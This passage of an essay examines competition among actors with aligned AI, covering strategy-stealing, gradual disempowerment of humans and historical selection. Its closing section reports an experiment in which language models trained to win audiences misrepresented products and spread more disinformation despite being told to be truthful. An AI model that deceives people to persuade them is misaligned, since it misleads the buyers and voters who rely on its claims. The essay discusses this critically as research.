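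The weekly doubling is unrealistic because every copy needs a computer, and Hanson notes that the number of uploads could grow only as fast as factories could build hardware for them. This limit would slow the programme's collapse but not prevent it. A better solution would be to pay each original person one income to share with all their copies. Anyone who made a million copies would then impoverish only their own lineage. But someone would have to enforce this rule against a rapidly growing number of people with a reason to oppose it.

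Space settlement would not make room for unlimited copying either. If a population started with one mind and doubled every year, it would reach about 10^60 minds after 200 years. Even at the speed of light, they could have spread only to the 10^5 or so stars within 200 light years, which would leave about 10^55 minds for each star. A star like the Sun contains about 10^57 atoms, so each mind would have about a hundred atoms to run on. A shortage of matter and energy would have stopped most of the copying long before then. With growth of 1% a year, the same increase would take about 14,000 years. Settlers could reach billions of stars in that time, but this would still be far too few.

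### Poor workers and rich owners

Hanson's uploads are people who work for themselves. An aligned AI works for its controller, so low pay for AI workers does not mean that the controller is poor. If an AI lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run, competition will push its fees down towards that amount, and everyone who needs a contract will get one cheaply. The "subsistence wage" pays for the AI's electricity and hardware. Copying the AI is an investment, like building another factory, and the owner has reason to make a copy only if it is likely to cover its costs.

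Much the same applies to Hanson's original scenario. He argued that people who never uploaded could stop working and still get richer, as long as they owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lent money to uploads. Their investment income would more than make up for their lost wages. He also warned that many people would not hold such a mix, since tax laws encourage them to put most of their wealth into a house.

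People who have only their labour to sell are in a much worse position. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models an economy where machines at first take only the few jobs they do best, and wages rise because machines make humans more productive in the rest. Later, machines take over most jobs, and human wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human work). New technology might keep wages up for a while by making workers more productive. In the long run, though, land and energy would be the scarce inputs, and investment cannot create more of them. Human workers would compete for these inputs with machines that might use them more efficiently.

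Much therefore depends on who owns the capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing unless strong redistribution, wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers. When the rich build more factories, each factory becomes less profitable and workers become more valuable, which limits the inequality that saving can cause. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. But once machines can do all the work, building more of them no longer makes workers more valuable, so this limit on inequality disappears.

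Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution it is 0.42. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, it would rise to about 0.75, the current figure for wealth. But public shares are much more unequally owned than houses, and are more likely to gain from automation. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income figure might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

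People would probably differ in how much they save and what returns they earn. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with people who were already among the wealthiest at the time of full automation, or their heirs, and specifically the ones who save the most and invest for the long run. Large investors may also earn more, because they can buy into promising private firms that are closed to small savers. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025.

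This forecast is conditional on full automation, weak redistribution and no great shocks to wealth. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a response to the essay, points out that the forecast involves many separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out, how much returns differ and who really bears the burden of a tax. Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In a multipolar future, nobody could impose that tax on everyone.

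Even at a Gini coefficient of 0.95, a tiny share of an enormous economy could make someone far richer than almost anyone today. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and growth does nothing for someone whose share is zero. Without taxes or gifts, people with no wealth could be destitute in a very rich world, even if no humans copied themselves and no AI disobeyed.

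Poverty among the copies would start to matter to people who own capital if the copies had claims of their own, such as the right to vote or own property. After 27 doublings, one voter would become 134 million, who could vote themselves a share of everyone else's wealth. Hanson expected that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes for this reason. Alignment might not prevent this, because even if aligned AIs did not seek the vote for their own purposes, a politician who controlled many of them would have a strong reason to get it for them. If copies could own property, they would receive some of the income that would otherwise go to their owners.

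The copies might also have moral claims, whether or not any law recognised them. If AI workers can suffer or enjoy their lives, then in a world with a few rich owners and trillions of workers on bare running costs, most people would be poor. A considerate owner might give AI workers time off or a better life than the work required. But this would raise costs and let an owner who didn't care undercut the considerate one, so moral concern for AI workers would be another non-competitive value.

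Finally, the owners might multiply. If a family's wealth grows by 5% a year and its membership by 6%, the average member gets about 1% poorer each year. Uploaded owners could multiply much faster. But as long as each lineage has to live on its own property, most of the damage falls on the lineage that multiplies. Its neighbours might have to pay more for land and energy, though those who already owned plenty of both would be safe or even gain from the higher prices. Malthus's farmers all became poorer because they shared the same fields and sold the same kind of labour, whereas owners with secure property and few descendants could avoid that outcome, at least for the wealth they already hold.

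### Would very rich actors stop competing?

The case for optimism starts with how much energy is available. If ten billion people divided the Sun's output equally, each would have about 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. It is hard to think what most people would do with it. Someone who loves gardens could have every garden she wanted and still reinvest almost all her energy, so her non-competitive spending would barely slow her growth. She would also have little reason to envy a neighbour who had ten times more.

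Wealth might also make people less willing to fight. Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel's 2023 paper *Growth and Civil War*, which describes two opposing effects. Prosperity gives people more to gain from robbing their neighbours, but it also means they get less satisfaction from each extra dollar. Garfinkel argues from empirical evidence that this satisfaction falls quickly enough as people get richer for the second effect to outweigh the first.

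A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose an actor can start a war that will either double its wealth or kill it. Measure wealth in multiples of bare subsistence, let W be the actor's wealth, and let its utility be the logarithm of W, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Death and bare subsistence both count as zero. The actor will fight only if its chance of dying is below

ln 2 ÷ ln 2W.

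At ten times subsistence, it would accept a risk of up to 23%. At a million times subsistence, it would accept less than 5%, because it has much more to lose and the prize is worth no more to it. If wants are satiable in this way, a world made rich by AI should be more peaceful, and its actors should find many more bargains acceptable.

The result depends completely on utility being logarithmic. An actor that values every unit of wealth equally would accept a risk of death of up to 50%, however rich it was. Assadi argues more generally that satiation is a contingent fact about modern human psychology and could change. Hanson gives a reason to expect that change, suggesting that evolution among uploads should favour utility that keeps rising in proportion to wealth until a lineage owns nearly everything in the world. No amount of wealth would satisfy such a lineage, but over short periods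 it would still be cautious, like the investors with logarithmic utility described earlier, because losing its capital would set back its growth.

Some ordinary human wants are hard to satisfy too. Trammell and Patel imagine "quadrillionaires" bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, which no amount of growth can give to all of them. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist could use every star in the galaxy. Abundance therefore reduces rivalry over food, comfort and safety much more than rivalry over status, ideology or the total amount of good in the universe.

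Abundance can also last for a very long time without being permanent. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If uploads needed the same, an owner with a ten-billionth of the Sun's output could support about 2 × 10^15 copies. Starting from a single upload and doubling every year, the population would reach that limit in 51 years. A fortune a thousand times larger would add ten more. An owner who made no copies could live on the same income for as long as the Sun kept shining. To stay rich, she would need a limit on the number of people with a claim to her share and some way to stop others from taking it. A larger fortune cannot replace either, although it might provide enough time to establish both.

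Satiable and insatiable actors may also be able to make a deal. If the garden-lover cares very little about any star after the first, she could give up her claim to a million distant stars in return for a guarantee that nobody will touch the one she has. A power-maximiser would gain enormously from this trade and lose almost nothing. The garden-lover would get everything she wanted for herself, but the trade would involve the lost opportunity that worries Bostrom. The deal would also have to hold after the power-maximiser had become a million times stronger than her.

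## Can careful and principled actors copy the winning strategy?

Much of Carlsmith's 2025 talk separates negative-sum competition from the harder problem of rivals who like the outcome. He is fairly optimistic about races that both sides regret, such as a missile race between two states that would rather build schools. Nobody wants such a race to continue, and better technology may help rivals make promises that hold. He worries more about contests in which good values put their holders at an inherent disadvantage, because the winners don't want to end them. A state that stops building missiles may persuade a reluctant rival to do the same, but it won't persuade a rival that enjoys building them. Carlsmith compares this to cooperating with a leopard. The two sides may still have other things to bargain over, but they don't both want to stop.

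He complains that Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* does not distinguish these cases well enough, and the complaint seems fair. In Alexander's multipolar trap, competitors get ahead by giving up some other value. For example, fishermen might start working on Sundays to keep up with their rivals. If they all miss their day of rest, they can vote to close the harbour on Sundays, and all will be better off. But if the boats pulling ahead belong to people who never cared about resting, those owners will vote against closing it. The boats go out on Sundays in either case, but better coordination helps only if the owners would rather stay at home.

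### Saving now and spending later

Good values are an inherent disadvantage only if their holders cannot do what the winners do. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. Suppose the player who moves second in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if she were moving second. If the strategy later called for the square she had already taken, she could play anywhere else. An extra cross never hurts, so she would win too. The players cannot both win, so no such strategy exists. The proof shows only that anything the second player could achieve is also open to the first. It does not involve watching an opponent and imitating the moves.

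Good values may have no inherent disadvantage if their holders are patient, as Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Suppose an altruist wants to fill the universe with happy people and an egoist wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist would be foolish to start creating happy people straight away while the egoist expanded unchecked. She does better to gather and defend resources exactly as he does, then use them to create happy people at the end. Carl Shulman has applied similar reasoning to the settlement of space.

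In the earlier arithmetic, B fell behind A because it spent part of its income every year. If B spends nothing until the end, it finishes level with A and has more to spend than if it had spent along the way. An actor that waits until A's wealth has grown a thousandfold ends up twice as wealthy as it would have been if it had spent a tenth of its income every year.

People and organisations have rarely put growth first in order to serve their values later. Christiano thinks this is partly because animals, including humans, seldom plan backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives such as hunger and ambition, which spread because they led to more offspring. Similarly, an organisation that values growth for its own sake expands easily, while a charity that tries to grow first and do good later tends to compromise its purpose. People also pass on their values very inaccurately. A foundation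 can last for generations only by hiring new staff, who gradually shift its goals back towards what people in general want. Machines that planned well and copied themselves accurately might remove both obstacles. Christiano argues that selection would then stop favouring some long-term values over others.

A commenter on *Why might the future be good?* doubted that such machines would arrive in time, because systems that keep their values and plan for the distant future might be less efficient than cruder designs and lose to them early on. Christiano replied that a competitor who cannot reason about the future is weak in the long run, unless it wins irreversibly, for example by killing everyone else. He thought people would probably manage the transition, but he put the probability below 90%. A later reply, *Should we expect the future to be good*, argues that even without fanatics, we should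 doubt that people with our values will have disproportionate influence, and that even if they did, they might not make the future go well.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states the claim more exactly. For any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide how to use later. Christiano was writing about AI that pursues its own goals, but the reasoning also applies to a power-maximiser with obedient AI. Suppose power-maximisers control 1% of the world's resources and everyone else is divided into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group competes as effectively as the power-maximisers, all hundred are in the same position and each can expect a hundredth of whatever there is to win, so everyone else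 can expect to keep 99% between them. Christiano credits this symmetry argument to Jessica Taylor.

The argument is less comforting if careful people are a minority. A minority that copies a majority's habit of favouring its own members gains much less than a majority that copies the same habit from a minority.

The argument also assumes that people invest their resources for the long run, which most people don't do. Christiano thinks this gives more patient rivals only a one-time advantage. Suppose power-maximisers own 1% of the world's resources and invest all of it for the long run, while everyone else owns the other 99% and invests a tenth of it. Everyone else still ends up with about 91% of the future. If they invest only a hundredth, they end up with about half. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value, and that people might wish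 on reflection that they had cared more about the long term.

Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default, not a proven result, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers a failure to align AI the most important, but several of the others would remain even if every AI were aligned. One later reviewer of the essay found the list so persuasive that they came to think the assumption was mostly false.

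### Strategies that are not open to everyone

Copying the winning strategy works only if the resources an actor gathers are still useful to it at the end. Suppose a new way of mining makes an economy grow 1% faster but ruins the land for any other use. A power-maximiser will use it. Someone who is saving the land for a forest will not, and neither will an agent that wants to cover the land with paperclips, AI safety's stock example of a pointless goal. Carlsmith notes that the forest-lover and the paperclip-maker could agree to avoid this kind of waste, while the power-maximiser would refuse. He thinks this is the most worrying way for the assumption that careful actors can copy the winning strategy to fail. How much this waste matters depends on how long the contest lasts. An actor that grows 1% more slowly than its rival is in the same position as one spending 1% of its income, so its relative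 wealth halves only after growth on a cosmic scale.

Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he can pick the best-performing values out of all possible ones. Tyrants and fanatics also have things they want to protect and things they refuse to do, so a typical bad actor might be as disadvantaged as a good one. The problem is real only if someone holds the power-maximiser's values or competition produces them. Carlsmith thinks competition might, since an actor may gain an advantage by starting to value wealth or territory for its own sake.

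Moral rules are harder to postpone than pleasures such as concerts. Someone who thinks lying is wrong cannot lie for a century and make up for it by being honest later. Carlsmith finds it unsurprising that the strategy-stealing assumption came from a tradition that judges actions by their consequences. People in that tradition can accept almost any means if the results are good enough, so they rule out fewer strategies.

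Careful and principled actors might refuse to copy some strategies. The most competitive way to run an economy might involve widespread suffering, exploitation or tyranny, and an altruist who copied it would cause what she most wanted to prevent. She might still accept this if the suffering were small compared with the good she could do later, but a rival who didn't mind suffering would never face that choice. Wei Dai suggests that a rival might even deliberately choose a cruel strategy so that kinder actors could not copy it. Christiano was unsure whether this would be possible. Liberal societies have done well over the past hundred years without such cruelty, but Carlsmith warns that a century is not much evidence about all possible political arrangements.

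Actors who don't mind if the world ends can take risks that others can't. Suppose a technology doubles its user's wealth each time it works, but each use has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. After ten uses, there is about a 35% chance that anyone is still alive, and if so the reckless user is about a thousand times richer. A careful rival could keep up by also using it ten times, but this would cut everyone's chance of survival to about 12%. Threats can be just as hard to copy. In one of Christiano's examples, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% would gain nothing by making the same threat, since they already have nearly everything.

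An actor that cares about people also has to protect them. Humans need food, clean air and working ecosystems, so an actor that cared only about machines could threaten its rivals with an engineered plague, and they could not threaten it in the same way. Christiano notes that machines might instead be more vulnerable than humans, because they depend on a lot of complex infrastructure. As a last resort, an AI might put people into cold storage and revive them later, which he thinks would work but almost certainly won't be necessary.

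One commenter objected that a cowboy who has already been shot in a duel gains nothing by noticing that "shoot first" was the winning strategy. Another replied that the assumption is about which strategies are available, and does not require anyone to copy an opponent's moves after seeing them. This answers the objection about timing, but actors can also differ in what they are willing to do. Suppose that any of the hundred groups could win everything by a surprise attack, but only the power-maximisers would do it. The other 99 groups would lose everything, even though they had the same option.

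Some actors save money by not caring what their successors want. A family that wants its great-grandchildren to love music has to teach them, and may have to avoid technologies that would change what they enjoy. A family that doesn't care can skip the teaching and use those technologies. Christiano worries less about ordinary change between generations, because he thinks later generations may be right where earlier ones were wrong. A sixteenth-century noble who agreed with him could have just waited, and tried to stop civilisation from doing anything rash. Christiano worries more about unprecedented changes, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want. He also thinks institutions might drift if large groups work best when they pursue short-term, easily measured results.

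It may also be easier to convert people to a simple creed, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle set of values, and people with subtle values cannot copy that advantage. Persuasion is a danger even to someone with a perfectly loyal AI, because the AI does whatever she wants and a rival can change what she wants. She could protect herself by talking to almost no one, but she would give up a lot, especially if she hoped to work out what is good by discussing it with other people.

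### What it costs to stop and think

Careful actors may also fall behind because they take time to reflect. If wealth doubles every year and one of two equal actors stops growing for a year to think about what it wants, it ends the year with half its rival's wealth. More generally, if wealth doubles every D years, an actor that pauses for T years ends up with

2^(−T/D)

of its rival's wealth. The table gives some examples.

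| Time for wealth to double | After a 1-year pause | After a 10-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years (growth of about 5% a year) | 95% | 61% |
| 1 year | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 month | 0.02% | about 1/10^36 |

If wealth grew by 5% a year, taking ten years to think would be expensive but bearable. In the economy Hanson imagined for uploads, which doubles every month or so, taking even one year would be ruinous.

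A careful actor that pauses its growth loses ground only once. When it starts growing again, the ratio of its wealth to its competitors' wealth stays constant, whereas an actor that keeps spending part of its income falls further behind for as long as growth continues. Pausing while competitors' wealth doubles once reduces an actor's relative wealth as much as spending a tenth of its income while their wealth doubles ten times.

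An actor that keeps growing while it reflects loses only the cost of supporting the people who reflect. Suppose an AI manages a country's investments while its citizens debate ethics, and the debate uses a thousandth of the country's income. By the time an otherwise identical rival that held no debate has doubled its wealth ten times, the country has about 99% as much wealth as the rival. If the country had stopped growing during the debate, it would have about a thousandth as much as the rival.

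Christiano calls this "decoupling" reflection from competition. Two people, Alice and Bob, let their AIs make money, fight wars and protect them while the two of them work out what they want. Later, they tell the AIs how to use what the AIs have won. He thinks a general pause would be much harder to arrange, because Alice and Bob would have to stop any economic development that might give one of them an edge later. He imagines people reflecting for at least ten years, and perhaps for a generation, though he concedes this may not be realistic.

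Decoupling works better for questions about ends than for questions about means. The music-loving country in the earlier example holds years of public debate before it adopts technology that might do harm. It can't leave its AI to compete in the meantime, because the debate is about whether the AI should use the technology. The country falls behind while it waits for an answer, but an answer that comes after it adopts the technology may be too late. Less cautious actors could therefore have an advantage even when they make mistakes by their own standards.

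### What decoupling requires

Alice needs an AI that can gather influence before she knows how she wants to use that influence. Wei Dai doubts that an AI can do this well and still defer to its user. He imagines playing chess against a superhuman AI. He could tell that his opponent was taking better positions, but he could do nothing about it except let his own AI make every decision.

Christiano replies that the user doesn't need to understand the strategy. She can ask her AI to acquire influence that she can later use for whatever she decides she wants, and to keep her in control of it. The AI can then use everything a rival's AI would know to look for plans that are useful for many purposes. This seems a good answer if the AI thoroughly understands what it means for her to stay in control. An AI that only followed specific orders could obey them perfectly and still lose the competition.

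Another commenter pointed out that competition tends to spread into unfamiliar situations, where the user may not know what she wants. To instruct her AI, she would have to work that out quickly and under pressure, which delegating was meant to spare her.

Alice's AI must also keep her options open. She can spend money on almost anything later, but she can't restore an ancient forest her AI has cut down, or take back a promise it has made binding. Christiano worries that people will use AI to lock in hasty opinions, and he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, although he calls this paternalistic. Yet some commitments are easier to make early. Before Alice and Bob know who will end up stronger, each might gladly promise to treat the other with respect. If they talk slowly while their AIs compete quickly, one of them may be far ahead before they have agreed on anything,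 and will have much less reason to make that promise.

Finally, Alice's values have to survive years of competition. Christiano accepts that she and Bob would become different people if they competed in person for many years. He hopes AI could keep them out of the competition, but they would still talk to each other and to everyone else. People use such conversations both to learn and to manipulate one another, so he doesn't expect to separate reflection from competition completely.

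Wei Dai raises the possibility that people reason well only because competition punishes those who don't. He argues that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest or match their rivals' living standards. A society whose AI protected it from the consequences of its mistakes might drift into worse habits of thought, with nothing to correct them. Christiano shares some of this concern. He calls competition an important check on people's thinking and finds losing it scary, though on balance he favours decoupling.

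Wei Dai and Christiano disagree about how much is at stake. Wei Dai thinks failures of reflection could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guesses that mistakes the wisest people alive today could avoid would reduce it by 10%, and that harder mistakes would reduce it by another 10%. He thinks competition might halve the losses from the easier mistakes but would do little about the harder ones. On his figures, competition would prevent a loss of about five percentage points, which is a small benefit if competition also threatens to erode most of what people value. All these numbers are guesses. Wei Dai says he has no direct evidence that a society's reasoning can decline permanently, only examples of what he considers severe decline at present.

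### Handing decisions to AI

If delegating to AI is the way to keep up, competition will push people to delegate even when they would rather not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way without any AI seizing power. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because they need people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what firms produce. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting companies, but the paper suggests that the systems' dependence on human work may matter more. It also suggests that this dependence is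 easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Competition could end this dependence. A company that insists on human approval for every investment will be slower than one that lets AI decide, and may eventually fail. A government that relies on humans for defence and economic planning may fall behind governments that give AI more power. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that do not apply to AI. When people expect machines to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it, which makes the machines harder to do without. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist these pressures to eventually lose out to those who don't.

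Their closest precedent is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens' work. Such a government has less need to respond to its citizens. A government funded by taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position, and it might also have automated police and soldiers that never refused an order.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to restrain the economy, or on voters to restrain governments, may not work because attempts to fix one system can weaken another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it even though it no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but have less and less influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land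 and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, all this could happen even if every AI system did the task it was given. But if the systems are aligned in the stronger sense of reliably doing what their controllers want, handing decisions to them does not automatically transfer power to them. Someone who lets a loyal AI choose her investments still owns them, and she can tell the AI to keep her in control, as Christiano suggests. The clearest losers would be people who have influence only because others need their work, their taxes or their obedience. Owners and rulers might also lose control if their AIs made too many decisions too quickly for any human to follow, or if a culture made largely by AI changed what they wanted.

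Carlsmith thinks the clearest way to describe what is still frightening after alignment is that holding some values is itself a competitive disadvantage. On this view, a company that keeps humans in charge because it values human control in itself is at a disadvantage, like the country that pays for orchestras. The strategy-stealing reply would be that the company can hand decisions to AI now and take them back later. But this works only if people still have the power, skills and desire to take them back.

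Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with no meaningful opposition. Their account includes feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it. In real societies, people interpret events and act on what they expect. Jedlička's example is a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause a sudden break in social life before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". He also cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

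This is a good reason to doubt that the loss of control would be smooth or quietly accepted, but a weaker reason to expect that people would prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that pressure from one system spreads to the others and that AI may give states enough influence over culture to make organising harder. They also admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A country where a popular movement succeeded would still have to compete with countries where none had. Jedlička expects different political systems to adopt AI at different speeds, and sees this as one reason the future could branch in many directions. But if countries that keep humans in charge grow more slowly than the rest, these differences also allow competition to select against those countries.

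## What has competition done to values so far?

Competition has at least once changed how nearly everyone lives, if Assadi is right that farmers displaced healthier foragers. Nobody could have decided against this, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across a continent. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it.

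### Did farmers displace healthier foragers?

This account needs evidence both that farmers replaced foragers, rather than just teaching them to farm, and that farming made people less healthy.

Assadi bases the first claim on a 1991 study by Robert Sokal and colleagues, though he calls his reading of it only plausible. Sokal's team compared the genes of living Europeans with the dates at which farming reached different parts of Europe. The two matched to some extent, as they would if farmers had moved and multiplied. But living people's genes also reflect thousands of years of later migration, and many archaeologists thought that foragers had mostly taken up farming by copying their neighbours.

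DNA from ancient skeletons has since supported the view that farmers replaced foragers in central Europe, where the first farmers descended mostly from people who had come from what is now Turkey. But forager ancestry became more common again in later European farming communities, so the foragers had not all died out. In central Turkey, the first farmers seem to have descended mainly from local foragers. Farming therefore spread through both population growth and imitation, in proportions that varied by place.

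For the second claim, Assadi cites reviews by Clark Spencer Larsen (1995) and Patricia Lambert (2009). In many regions, the skeletons of early farmers have more decayed teeth and more marks of infection and poor nutrition than those of foragers. The farmers still had more descendants. A settled life probably let women have children at shorter intervals, which could outweigh the extra deaths.

Health is hard to judge from bones, though, because many diseases take a long time to mark a skeleton, as James Wood and colleagues pointed out in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992). People who die within days of falling ill leave unmarked bones, so scarred bones can be a sign that someone was strong enough to survive for years. A cemetery full of scarred bones could belong to the healthier population. This is a reason to doubt comparisons based on a single kind of mark, but it is a weaker objection when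 teeth, height and signs of infection all support the same conclusion.

The farmers' advantage need not have been large. If their numbers grew just 0.1% a year faster than the foragers', the ratio of farmers to foragers would have increased about 150-fold in five thousand years.

The spread of farming matches the worry well in some respects. Many independent groups were involved, nobody could impose rules on all of them, and the differences between them lasted for generations. But farming spread as a practice rather than a change in values, and nothing suggests that farmers cared less than foragers about having healthy children. Farmers may have wanted much the same things as foragers and got less of them. The foragers also had no advisers to tell them where the process was leading, as aligned AI perhaps could.

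It is also unclear when to judge the result. A forager shown the life of an early farmer would probably have refused it. Most people today would probably not want to undo the change, because cities, medicine and recorded music all depend on farming. If competition can make things worse for several thousand years and then better, we can infer little about how the process ends from conditions partway through.

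### Rivalry between states

Dafoe applied similar reasoning to technology in general in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to criticize the view that inventions drive history and people merely adapt. Dafoe thinks a more careful version is valuable, and proposes a mechanism for it, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. People can combine tools, laws and customs in many ways, but some combinations make a society poor or weak. Economic and military rivals then outgrow it, conquer it or frighten it into changing, so the range of arrangements that survive is much narrower than the range people might have liked.

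Dafoe accepts that his opponents can also be right when they argue that people shape technology through politics, taste and accident. He thinks this depends mainly on the scale at which one looks. Someone who studies one factory over ten years will find people making choices, but across many countries and several centuries, the choices that weakened a country may have mostly disappeared.

Japan's history fits both descriptions. From the 1630s, its rulers severely restricted foreign trade and contact for more than two centuries. An observer in 1800 could reasonably have concluded that Japan had chosen its own way of life. In 1853, American warships arrived to demand that the country open its ports. By 1876, a new government had introduced conscription, ended the stipends of the samurai (the hereditary warrior class) and forbidden most of them to wear swords in public. But Japan kept its language,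 its emperor and much of its religion, so foreign pressure constrained some arrangements far more than others.

This selectivity makes the thesis hard to test, because one can always say that a custom that disappeared was a competitive burden and that one that survived must have been harmless. A fair test would have to identify in advance which institutions weaken a state, then check whether they disappear more often than others.

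Rival states are still the closest historical match for a multipolar future, because they competed for centuries with no authority above them. However, the evidence is about institutions, which can change while the values behind them stay the same. For example, Japan's reformers built a modern army largely to keep foreigners from ruling the country, which was also one of the old government's reasons for keeping foreigners out.

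### Costly practices that have survived

Much of what people do today looks like a competitive burden. Assadi's main example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. He argues that relaxing the restrictions could give these countries more energy and reduce their losses from illness and pollution. He also mentions political constitutions and features of world religions, which have lasted a long time without obviously being the most advantageous. If competition were as powerful as Dafoe's thesis suggests, one might expect it to have removed more of these by now.

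Assadi thinks the values that have survived competition may not last, because the conditions that protect them may be temporary. Incomes far above subsistence let societies tolerate some waste, and technology changes too quickly for selection to eliminate it. He cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which would not be a mistake if war stopped changing.

Even if selection were certain to remove a costly practice eventually, we would expect the practice to survive for half a century if it slowed growth only slightly. Suppose restrictions on nuclear power lower a country's growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year. After fifty years, its economy is about 5% smaller than it would have been. That loss is too small to threaten the country's independence, and hardly anyone would notice it among the effects of wars, elections and oil prices.

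Religions are a better counterexample, since several have lasted for well over a thousand years, through many changes of technology. But their demanding practices may bring offsetting advantages. A day of rest, a fast or a tithe uses up time or money, but it may also hold a community together or encourage large families, as with the Hutterites. A real counterexample to selection would be a practice that has lasted for many centuries, demands a lot and brings no such advantage, but such practices are hard to identify with any confidence.

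### Language models that compete for an audience

Unlike historians, experimenters can apply competitive pressure to one group and compare it with another. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience and checked whether they became less honest. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real descriptions of electronics, biographies of political candidates and news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

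During training, a model wrote two versions of a message from the same facts. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini but with different life stories, each chose the version they preferred and explained why. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the version the majority preferred. In the other, which El and Zou call text feedback, it also learned to predict what the simulated people would say about both versions.

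El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained original on about a thousand new products, candidates or stories. If training had no effect, the trained model would win half the time. With text feedback, Qwen won 50.5% of the sales contests, 53.0% of the elections and 57.5% of the contests for attention. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%, respectively. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows how often it found harmful content before and after this training.

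| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The gain in sales came from simulated customers, but real people also preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time when El and Zou showed them 925 pairs of pitches.

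The percentages in the paper's summary make the effects look larger than they are. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The 6.3% rise in sales reported alongside it comes from the other training method. Some of the harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, sex, income and education but no life story. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by an average of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

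The results only partly support what the name "Moloch's Bargain" implies, which is that the models succeeded by becoming less honest. Qwen misrepresented products about 40% more often after training but won almost no extra sales. Llama gained attention on social media while spreading less disinformation. In the other cases, dishonesty and success often rose together, but a model trained to be both persuasive and honest might have done just as well.

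The simulated markets also lacked most of what punishes liars. No customer received the watch case, saw what it was made of and left a bad review. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can check claims, might penalise fabrications. They did run into one restraint when OpenAI's service refused to let them train a model on election material, but they found no similar block for sales or social media.

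The experiment is imperfect evidence about a world of aligned AI, because the models became less truthful despite instructions to be truthful. They were therefore not fully aligned with anyone who meant those instructions, and a seller who cared about honesty would have a reason to reject the trained model. The experiment shows that selecting only for sales can produce dishonesty that nobody requested, but it doesn't show that honest sellers lose ground to dishonest ones over time.

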